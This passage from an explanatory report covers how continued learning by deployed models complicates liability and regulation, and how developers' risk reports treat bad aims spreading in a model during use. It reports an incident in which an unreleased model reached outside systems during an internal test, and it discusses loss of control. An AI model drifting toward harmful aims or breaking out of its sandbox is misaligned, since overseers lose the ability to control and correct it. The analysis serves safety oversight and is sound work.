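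Liability would also become harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes care to keep its model from discriminating by race, a software firm adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate over months of use. The agent caused the change but understands the model least of the three. Laboratories are natural targets for regulation at present because they both understand and control their models. Continued learning would pass some of that control to people with much less expertise.

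Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for regulators to monitor individual copies, which would threaten users' privacy, or to regulate how developers allow models to change. The second approach would suit the two booking assistants described earlier, because a regulator could require the capped, readable file of lessons without reading any customer's conversations.

### What developers report

Companies that build the most capable models publish reports on each model's risks. In spring 2026 Mallen checked several of these reports for discussion of bad aims spreading while a model is in use, and Redwood Research published his findings.

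| Developer | Report | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos risk report | Discusses the danger explicitly |
| Meta | Muse Spark safety report | Assesses the risk of losing control of the model, but omits this route |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 system card | Gives evidence on related matters such as monitoring, but omits this route |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 system card | No substantive analysis of losing control |
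| xAI | Grok 4.1 model card | No substantive analysis of losing control |

Mallen objected that the overall risk assessment in the later sections of Anthropic's report never referred to the report's analysis of this danger. He asked the company to treat the spread of bad aims as a separate path to disaster, and to consider whether a model's motives stay stable throughout its use instead of assuming that they do.

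He also doubted that the absence of such spread in earlier models shows that the next, slightly better one will not have it either, though companies may find that argument tempting. He thought a clean record from weaker models is little evidence of how the first model that is capable enough will behave.

It is unclear how far the reports of autumn 2026 have closed this gap. Developers have been revising the frameworks behind them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published an account of how its practices match the EU's Code of Practice and California's law on frontier models. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), it began rewriting its safety rules and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test. The changes eWeek describes concern the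 security of OpenAI's research systems, including sandboxes, network access and permissions.
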